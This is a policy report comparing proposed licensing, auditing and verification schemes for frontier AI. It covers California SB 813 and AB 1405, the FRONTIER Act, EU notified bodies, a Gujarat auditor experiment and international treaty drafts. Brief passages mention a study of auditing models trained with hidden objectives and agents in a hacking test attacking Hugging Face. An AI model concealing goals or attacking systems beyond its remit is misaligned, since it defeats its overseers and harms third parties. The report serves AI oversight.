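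*SB 813* (2026), as posted on GovBuddy, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests it plans to use. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses a reasonable market rate, but its fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also decide how it will suspend or end a designation, for instance because of a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

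Designation is a form of accreditation, since the state vouches for an IVO's competence but does not require developers to hire one. A developer that does hire one gets no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Designation could still become valuable if insurers or large customers insisted on a designated IVO.

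The governor signed a companion law on the same day. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors, from 1 January 2029, to register with the same agency before selling or conducting audits of the AI controls that companies need to comply with state law. Auditors must list their certifications, describe their procedures and pay a fee. The law doesn't require the agency to test their competence, and the public register must state that the state does not endorse the auditors listed.

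Independence rules also prohibit registered auditors from auditing their own work or assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. An earlier draft of the law would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the agency passes complaints about them to the state's accountancy board. The agency can remove any other auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Registration therefore has some of the force of a licence, but only after a problem has occurred.

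The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors, according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal. That is a fair criticism of both laws, although a register at least shows who is selling audits and gives dissatisfied clients and employees somewhere to complain.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes much further. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

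The bill would require "large" developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, much like the audit in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the safety measures are good enough. The IVO's review addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit and of ISO/IEC 42001, which is that a developer can pass by keeping weak promises.

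To get a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, an IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. Once a developer had hired it, the IVO would:

- have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models that only the developer's own staff use;
- report at least every six months, sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time;
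- send a further report within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable finding no longer held;
- tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Sending reports to the developer and the government at the same time is a simple and useful rule, because the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees the findings. The IVO could not stop a model, but the Secretary could do so through an emergency order that initially lasts 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

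The standard the IVO must apply is much less practical. Under the bill, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, which makes it $30 billion. Nobody can currently measure that chance well enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two competent and honest IVOs could easily disagree.

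The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on grounds such as a misleading plan, lost independence or obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. An IVO might therefore recommend every precaution it could think of, which would protect its licence but make the important recommendations harder to spot.

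Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his framework, praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable for "real-world outcomes". That works well for frequent harms but badly for catastrophes, because even a careless verifier will usually have a clean record. Suppose a good verifier's clients each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a careless verifier's clients each have a 2% chance. If each verifier has three clients for five years, the careless one has a 74% chance of seeing no catastrophe, compared with 86% for the good one, so the government could not tell them apart by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened.

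Revocation matters more because the FRONTIER Act would largely protect IVOs from lawsuits, the other sanction against them. Ball's proposal would instead protect developers from some lawsuits. Under the Act, a victim of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A claim like Elisabeth Schmitt's against TÜV Rheinland, which argued that the certifier should have checked more carefully, would fail. Without some protection, though, few firms might be willing to assess models that could cause far more damage than the firms could pay for.

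The table applies the three questions from the beginning of the report to both layers.

| Document | Unlawful to operate without it? | Who issues it? | Who can withdraw it, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private regulator's licence (Ball) | No, but its certificates would give developers no legal protection | A government commission | The commission, if the body was negligent; no set deadline |
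| Developer's certificate (Ball) | No, but the developer could face lawsuits over misuse | A licensed private body | That body; the protection also ends if the body loses its licence |
| IVO designation (SB 813) | No | California's Government Operations Agency | The agency, under procedures due by 2028 |
| Auditor's registration (AB 1405) | Yes, for audits of compliance with state law, from 2029 | The same agency | The agency, after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem |
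| IVO licence (FRONTIER Act) | Yes, for anyone acting as an IVO | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary, who must revoke it on certain grounds |
| IVO's report on a developer (FRONTIER Act) | A very large developer must hire an IVO, but the report need not be favourable | The IVO | The IVO must correct it within seven days of finding it invalid, but can't stop the developer |

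Only the FRONTIER Act would fully license certifiers, by requiring a review of their merits and banning anyone from working as an IVO without permission. None of the three schemes requires developers to pass an assessment in order to operate.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit and verification duties on frontier developers. Trahan's office says this is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill probably wouldn't block SB 813, because SB 813 doesn't require developers to do anything.

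### European notified bodies and ordinary accreditation

The EU has used a two-layer system for decades. When EU law requires an outside assessment of a product, such as a medical device, the manufacturer hires a "notified body". It is called that because the member state that designates it as fit for the work notifies the European Commission and the other states. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it audited the maker of the faulty breast implants. The AI Act uses notified bodies for the minority of high-risk systems that need outside assessment.

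Accreditation shows that a certifier is competent, while designation authorizes it to issue the certificates that manufacturers legally need to sell certain products. Both involve experts examining the certifier's staff, procedures and independence, and a certifier often uses its accreditation as evidence when it applies to become a notified body. A certifier that loses its designation can no longer issue the legally required certificates, though a test laboratory that loses its accreditation may still run tests for anyone who trusts it.

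A careless certifier is more dangerous when its certificates have legal force, especially since a manufacturer may choose a notified body from any EU member state. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a new artificial hip, whose design copied one that had already harmed patients, and found notified bodies willing to approve it.

After that investigation and the breast implant scandal, the EU tightened its supervision. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the assessment of anyone applying to certify medical devices, which makes it harder for one country to approve weak certifiers. The national authority must then visit each certifier every year. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment, and must disclose any earlier refusal. None of the American schemes has an equivalent of this last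 rule, though the FRONTIER Act's regulations could add one.

EU law also handles the clients of a certifier that loses its status better than Ball's proposal does. Under the AI Act, certificates that the certifier properly issued stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility for them. The new body then has time to do its own assessment, and the authority can act against a bad certifier without punishing all its clients. But this also weakens the incentive Ball wanted to give clients to avoid lax certifiers.

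### What an accredited AI test laboratory would need

Accrediting a test laboratory is more demanding than registering an auditor, because the assessors look at particular tests. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water has to use a method that it or others have shown to work, keep its instruments calibrated and state how uncertain its results are. It also takes part in comparisons where an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories. If 19 report about 10 micrograms per litre and the twentieth reports 25, the twentieth has to explain why its result differs.

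The laboratories that check the speed of chips bound for China can work in much the same way, because engineers agree on what FLOP/s means and how to measure it. A laboratory that tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon lacks three things that the water laboratory has.

AI model testing lacks an agreed method. One tester may ask a model 200 written questions, while another gives it software tools and spends two weeks looking for ways around its refusals. The second tester will usually find more, but there is no accepted rule for how much effort is enough. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act ask each prospective certifier to propose its own methods. This encourages new ideas while nobody knows the best test, but results from different certifiers may not be comparable.

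AI testing also lacks reference tasks, the equivalent of a water sample with a known amount of lead. Researchers can create similar tasks by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking testers to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried this with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study led by Anthropic. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. An accreditation body could use such models to test laboratories, and the result suggests that it should also ask what access a laboratory normally gets. It would have to keep replacing the models, because testers would soon learn the answers. A laboratory that is good at finding planted faults might also miss one that arose naturally.

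The third missing piece is repeatability. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may change the model between one test and the next. Even with a fixed model and an honest laboratory, the result of a small test depends heavily on chance. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests. A model that really refuses 94% should fail, but on a test of 200 requests it has about a 34% chance of passing. If the developer can go to three laboratories and publish only the best result, the chance rises to about 71%. With 2,000 requests, the chance of passing at a single laboratory falls to about 3%. Larger tests would help, as would a version of the EU's rule that makes companies disclose earlier refusals by certifiers.

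Governments can still use AI test laboratories now. An accreditation body could start with the tests that are easiest to repeat, such as checking whether a model refuses a fixed set of requests, and state clearly that the accreditation covers only those. Otherwise, a laboratory accredited for refusal tests could use its status to sell judgements about deception or loss of control, for which no accepted test exists.

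### Gujarat's pollution auditors

An auditor's competence is of little use if the auditor has a reason to lie. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many polluting factories to have a private audit every year. The factory traditionally chose and paid its auditor, who sent the report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed official approval and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Neither of California's laws has such a limit.

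Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 factories and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
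- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

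Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate improvement compared with how much factories typically differ from one another. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely and could now see who was responsible.

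The experiment has limits as evidence about AI. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. An engineer with the right equipment could repeat the auditors' measurements, but no measurement can check an AI auditor's opinion that a safety framework is adequate. Large accounting and testing firms may also have more reputation to lose than a small environmental consultancy in Gujarat.

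But the old system in Gujarat is uncomfortably similar to the American plans for AI. The state approved the auditors and the law required the audits, yet most of the auditors' reports on the worst factories were wrong.

### When developers choose and pay their own auditors

SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit rules forbid fees that depend on the result. This restriction is sensible but easy to get around, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year. If an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, an unfavourable report puts $15 million at risk. Suppose the auditor's licence is worth $60 million and the government would revoke it if it discovered a false report. An auditor that cared only about money would lie unless the chance of discovery was above 25%, since 25% of $60 million is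 $15 million.

Random assignment removes the $15 million from this calculation, because the developer no longer decides who gets the contract. Repeating some of the auditor's work raises the chance of discovery. Either change would help on its own, which is useful because random assignment may be difficult for AI. Only a few organisations can assess the most advanced models, and some of these may specialise in security or biology.

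The small number of developers makes the problem worse than it was in Gujarat. An environmental auditor who lost one factory as a client could find another among hundreds. Under the FRONTIER Act, only three or four developers might be legally required to hire an IVO, and losing any one of them could put an IVO out of business.

Random assignment would also undo part of Ball's plan, in which developers choose among private regulators so that the better ones grow. Developers will prefer regulators that are quick, cheap and knowledgeable, but also ones that are lenient, and evidence from Gujarat suggests that lenient ones can outcompete stricter ones. One compromise would let developers choose whose standards they follow but have the commission pick the auditor.

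The FRONTIER Act already allows something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This would work best if officials chose some assessments at random and had a different IVO repeat the tests on the model. Reading the first IVO's files, the check that accreditation bodies mostly rely on, would be much weaker because a false report can have consistent paperwork.

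### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI developers to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. The NRC similarly stations inspectors at nuclear plants.

An evaluator who is on site every day can see things an annual auditor would miss. Someone watching OpenAI's hacking test in July might have noticed the agents attacking Hugging Face while it was happening. Embedded evaluators would also know which records should exist, so a developer would find it harder to hide a training run.

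The main weakness is that the promises are voluntary. No law stops the developer from choosing the evaluators, paying them or ending their access after an unwelcome report. Unlike an NRC inspector, an evaluator isn't backed by a public authority that could order the company to stop. People who work in the same building for years also tend to become friends, which is one reason the NRC has long limited how long an inspector may stay at one plant. A developer could make its pledge much more credible by letting an outside body choose the evaluators, pay them from a fund and replace them regularly, and by letting the evaluators report to the government without the developer's permission.

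The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is closer to Gujarat's old system. Its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) pick their own external auditors, and no public authority has to license those auditors or repeat their work. The companies are also due to hire the auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards on internal controls, so they may choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the audits should cover.

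The accord could be improved without waiting for Congress. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let NIST draw each company's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, excluding any with a conflict of interest. A second firm could then repeat a random fifth of the tests. If each company's audit cost $3 million, repeating a fifth of it would add roughly $600,000, which is trivial for companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI.

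## Treaty proposals

A national licence has no force abroad. If the United States licensed large training runs strictly, a developer could train its model in a country that didn't license them, and the model would be just as dangerous to Americans. Since 2023 researchers have drafted several international regimes to deal with this, but governments have adopted none of them.

The drafts differ most in what the international body would oversee. In some, it judges states and leaves each state to regulate its own companies. In others, it inspects the facilities where chips run or decides whether a particular training run may go ahead. A body that only judges states is easier for governments to accept because it needs few inspectors and does not have to enter developers' offices, but it must rely on a lot of information it has not verified.

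### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies or models. Under this system, called jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would attest that a state's own regulation meets an agreed standard.

To qualify, a state would need suitable laws and a regulator capable of enforcing them. Trager and colleagues leave room for different kinds of law, but the version they sketch requires each state to issue three licences:

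- A model licence, for developing and deploying any model above a limit such as 10^24 FLOP. The developer would describe the training method, data and hardware in advance, and the regulator would be able to check that the project really ran on that hardware.
- A company licence, for firms that train with more than a set amount of compute. It would depend on the firm's security and its record of following the rules.
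- A data centre licence, for sites with more than, say, 1,000 data-centre chips and for the companies that run them. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers or projects.

The imaginary data centre near Kuala Lumpur, with its 1,000 H100s, would need a licence as soon as it added another chip. Malaysia would grant the licence, and only Malaysia could revoke it. If the Malaysian regulator became careless, the IAIO could withdraw Malaysia's certificate but could not act directly against the data centre.

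The IAIO would probably judge countries on their results as well as their laws. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering and assesses each country on 11 practical outcomes in addition to its laws.

Many states lack the experts to regulate AI developers, so the IAIO would offer to monitor companies on a state's behalf, while the state kept the power to punish them. This would save small countries a great deal of money, but it creates a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would be assessing its own monitoring when it certified the state. The plan reduces this conflict by giving monitoring and certification to different parts of the organisation, though both would answer to the same board. The standard for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers is stricter, since it forbids them to carry out their clients' internal audits.

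Trade would give states a reason to seek certification. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. The chip ban would be much easier to enforce, because a customs officer can inspect a crate of chips but can't tell whether an engineer designed a car's brakes with help from a model trained in an uncertified country. Forestry certifiers handle this kind of problem by tracking timber from owner to owner, and Trager and colleagues note that people can mark digital files in a similar way. But anyone can remove the mark from an AI's advice by retyping it.

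### How enforcement could become the default

A trade ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Suppose a state would lose $2 billion a year by refusing AI trade with an uncertified neighbour. The refusal would make every country a little safer, so each would like the others to bear the cost. If they all reason this way, nobody enforces the ban. This collective-action problem is a common reason for weak enforcement of international agreements.

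The remedy in the IAIO plan is to certify a state only if it has already written the trade bans into its own law. A state that dropped them would lose its certificate and face the same bans itself. Let *c* be the yearly cost of enforcing, *L* the yearly loss from exclusion and *p* the probability that the other members really would exclude the state. Enforcing pays if

*pL* > *c*.

With *c* at $2 billion and *L* at $50 billion, enforcing pays if *p* is above 4%. *p* should be high, because any member that kept trading with the excluded state would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would no longer require a joint effort by members, but avoiding it would.

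The inequality also shows where the scheme is fragile. At the start, when only a few small markets have joined, *L* may be less than *c*, so even certain exclusion is not much of a threat. Later, the danger is that a member is too important to exclude. If the United States stopped enforcing, the other members' own laws would require them to give up American models and American-designed chips, and most would probably break those laws. Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a key state could cause a cascade that leaves a weaker agreement or none.

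They also cite a 2022 review led by Steven Hoffman, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those tied to trade or finance did better. The second finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because governments may agree to trade penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to obey.

### Aviation, money laundering and shipping

The IAIO would copy three existing bodies. One is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines. ICAO can't ground a plane, but national regulators act on its standards. In May 2021 the American regulator, the FAA, decided that Mexico's oversight fell short of those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, by which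 time Mexico had reformed its aviation law. The FAA's judgement was about the state, but it cost Mexican airlines money and so gave them a reason to press for reform.

FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". It has no treaty behind it and can't fine anyone, but banks and investors heed its lists. Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This estimate is the best evidence that certifying states can work without a world regulator.

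Shipping shows how such a system can fail. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, sets standards and audits states, and each state is responsible for the ships that fly its flag. But shipowners can choose where to register their ships. Some countries earn fees by registering foreign ships, which gives them a reason to be lenient and attracts owners of badly maintained ships. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, lost its steering and spilled some 220,000 tonnes of oil off the coast of France. An American court later found that the owner had neglected the steering gear.

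In response, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. They now also publish a ranking of flags by how often inspectors detain their ships, and some large open registries, including Liberia's, do well on it. The system improved only after governments began inspecting ships as well as judging states.

AI developers could also seek out countries with easy licensing, as shipowners do when they choose a flag. A small country with cheap electricity might offer quick licences to anyone who built a data centre there. The European remedy of inspecting foreign ships in port would be harder to apply to data centres, which never leave the country that licensed them. A regulator in the customer's country can query a foreign model over the internet, but that won't show whether someone could steal the weights from the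 data centre.

### A draft treaty to cap computing

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning large models outright, although Miotti founded ControlAI, the group behind the domestic compute and training licences. States would prohibit the development, use and possession of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following suitable rules on matters such as security and outside audits. Each state would write those rules, so it could require a licence or something weaker.

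States would also report the size and location of their large concentrations of AI hardware. The treaty is much vaguer about who would check these reports, because its members only promise to negotiate in good faith over a protocol for independent inspections and an international agency to enforce the cap. Until the agency existed, no one outside a country's own government would inspect its data centres. The agency could later adjust the limits, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely.

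Two details of the draft would cause problems. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or shorter numbers because they are faster. On a literal reading, a developer could train a huge model with few operations that count. The ban on possession would also cover models that people already have. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them, so governments would have to search for copies on private computers.

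### Sixteen chips and two inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would cause human extinction. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a far more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

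Their draft counts operations in a way that avoids the 32-bit loophole, and it lets people go on using existing models. For new training it sets these limits:

| Computing used for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
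| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned |

The rule in the last row would stop people from taking models they had trained before the agreement and doing large-scale further training of the kind that produced OpenAI's o1.

For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total computing the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site, and either could refuse the run. They would allow only training methods from an approved list. This is a licence for a single training run, and a very unusual one, because a foreign government could veto it. A developer in France, for example, would need permission from both the United States and China.

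The site itself would be declared and inspected but not licensed. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a much lower threshold than ControlAI's, which is equivalent to about 100 H100s. Each state would have 120 days to find all such groups and move them into declared facilities, and would then update its register at least every 90 days. To move AI chips, a state would need the coalition's approval and would have to give at least 14 days' notice. Inside the facilities, the coalition could use resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the declared work. If it couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

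Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that size is too slow to be much use for a banned run. They assume half of the chips' top speed at 8-bit precision, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Sixteen chips then need

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or just over a week,

to reach the level where approval becomes necessary, and about two years to reach the banned level. In mid-2025 the 16 chips cost around $500,000, so few hobbyists would own that many.

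Like ControlAI's threshold, the cap would weaken as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After about 4.2 years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22 and need no approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

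The ban on "restricted research" is the most controversial part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it themselves. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But a few people could continue the research in secret on ordinary computers, without a data centre. A government could also use the ban to silence scientists it disliked.

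*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder alternative, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would keep training legal until tests show danger. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

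Governments might sign this treaty more readily, because they give up little unless an audit goes badly. But if one does, the country whose developer is furthest ahead would lose the most from a pause and so have the strongest reason to dispute the result. The treaty also depends on tests that work. MIRI's researchers prefer a fixed cap because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists and someone could steal it.

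### What the nuclear agency does and doesn't do

People often call for "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA checks whether states have reported their nuclear material truthfully, while national regulators, such as the NRC in the United States, license nuclear plants. Some people who make the comparison seem to think the IAEA is a world regulator that licenses the plants itself.

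Under the usual agreement, a state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then visit to count and weigh the material and install seals and cameras. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but it can't fine the operator or close the plant.

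Checking a state's declarations does little to reveal sites it leaves out. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information, but each state decides whether to accept it.

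Counting chips also isn't enough to verify compliance. An inspector who finds 92 kilograms of enriched uranium where a state declared 100 knows that some is missing. But finding all 10,000 declared chips in place doesn't show whether they have been running a model for customers or training a banned one. MIRI's draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring of what the chips do.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an inspection agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would help states harmonise their rules for large training runs, monitor their compliance and spread the benefits of AI. Under the agreement, only states with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, accept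 inspections and keep access to civilian nuclear technology.

As with the IAIO, an international body would certify states, but the plan relies on chips and avoids the harder task of tracing AI through other products. Belfield argues that chips may be even easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

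Refusing to sell chips only works on states that need to buy them. China already makes some of its own, and a state that has filled its data centres can ignore the agreement until the chips wear out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and those five don't have to accept full inspections. A chip treaty that gave the United States and China a similar privilege would exempt the two countries that matter most from full inspections.

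### Why certificates cross borders more easily than licences

If a laboratory in one country finds that a phone charger meets a safety standard, another country that uses the same standard and trusts the laboratory has little reason to repeat the test. Countries often agree not to repeat each other's tests through mutual recognition arrangements. The IEC, which sets electrical standards, runs one in which certifiers review each other's work. Trager and colleagues note that this arrangement forbids duplicate testing so that no country can use extra tests as a political weapon.

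A licence also depends on a country's laws and on how much risk its people will tolerate. A country that accepted foreign licences would let another government decide how much risk to allow, and could not revoke a licence if that government decided badly.

The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still decides for itself whether to license a medicine. They first agreed to share inspections in 1998, but the United States wanted to assess each European inspectorate first. It finished recognising all 28 in July 2019, after a new agreement. An American regulator can now read a European inspection report instead of sending its own staff.

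Countries can accept each other's licences when they share a minimum standard and someone checks that the issuing countries meet it. China, for example, accepts a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. The IAIO would try to do the same for AI. Once it had certified Malaysia, Japan could accept a model that Malaysia had licensed without examining the developer again.

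Trust in another country's certification can disappear quickly. Most of the world's aviation regulators had relied heavily on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After its second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again.

For AI, a certificate of a chip's speed should be the easiest for foreign governments to accept, because any competent laboratory can repeat the measurement. A security certificate for a data centre is harder to accept, because the foreign government must also trust the assessor's later visits. A government would be least willing to recognise a licence a rival had issued for training or releasing a powerful model.

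### Declared, licensed or certified?

The table shows how a large data centre would stand under each proposal. None of them would use a certificate for the site itself.

| Proposal | What the international body judges | Thresholds | Position of a large data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | States | For example, 10^24 FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a site | Licensed by its own state |
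| Inspection agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | States, with trial inspections of data centres later | 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Reported to its own state and audited |
| Compute cap treaty (Miotti) | Undecided, because states would still have to create the agency | 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP | Declared by its state, with inspections still to be negotiated |
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Facilities and training runs | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and 16 H100s for a site | Declared and continuously inspected |
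| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield, Martin and Barten) | Training runs above a threshold | A compute threshold | No licence, but auditors check the developer's security |

### A secret military data centre

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s hidden by a government on a military base would perform 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days and 10^25 in about four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

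Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, which excludes anything built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would therefore not cover AI work at a military base, even if everyone knew about it. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because private companies were training most of the leading models, and because arms control is slow and often fails. They didn't want to delay civilian rules while governments argued about weapons. But a state could keep its certificate while its army trained any model it wanted, and could move a civilian project onto a military base to escape the rules.

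Belfield's chip agreement would be more likely to detect diverted chips. It would give each advanced chip an identity number, record every change of owner in a register and audit a random sample. If a government had diverted 1,000 of the 10,000 chips declared at a site, auditors who checked 50 of the 10,000 would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. The audits would not detect chips that the government made itself or bought before the register began.

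Miotti's cap applies to armies as well as companies, but it relies on the government to report its own secret base.

MIRI's draft agreement also covers the military and has the strongest tools for detecting violations. The coalition would use its members' spies and satellites and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A member that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. The host might be able to remove 125 servers in that time, but the draft lets officials search vehicles leaving the site.

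The coalition's council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could order a challenge inspection only if both agreed, so either country could block an inspection of its own bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI's researchers used as a model, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no state has ever requested one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would be embarrassing. Inspecting sensitive declared sites would also be difficult, since the draft would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to them.

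A government that lost such a vote could still act alone. The draft permits sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, even in countries that never joined. These threats might be credible against a small state. Between two nuclear powers, carrying them out could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent, and each would know that the other was reluctant to do so.

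### A regulator that isn't independent

Suppose a country's AI regulator belongs to a ministry that owns a third of the country's leading AI developer. The regulator has good laws and well-qualified staff, but it approves everything the developer asks for.

The IAIO ought to catch this, because it would look at what the regulator achieves as well as what the law says, but Japan's experience suggests that it might not. An international convention on nuclear safety requires states to separate their nuclear regulator from bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan had joined the convention, but its regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted the industry. In 2007 a review team organised by the IAEA nevertheless found the regulator effectively independent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the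 regulators and the plant's owner, and Japan set up a new regulator outside the ministry.

The nuclear reviewers could at least visit power stations, whereas the IAIO would normally leave the most advanced developers to their national regulators, because governments fear that foreign assessors would steal technical secrets. Its assessors would therefore see mostly what the regulator chose to show them. Trager and colleagues suggest that leading states might also assess foreign regulators themselves, as the FAA does, but worry that this would make the IAIO's certificate less valuable.

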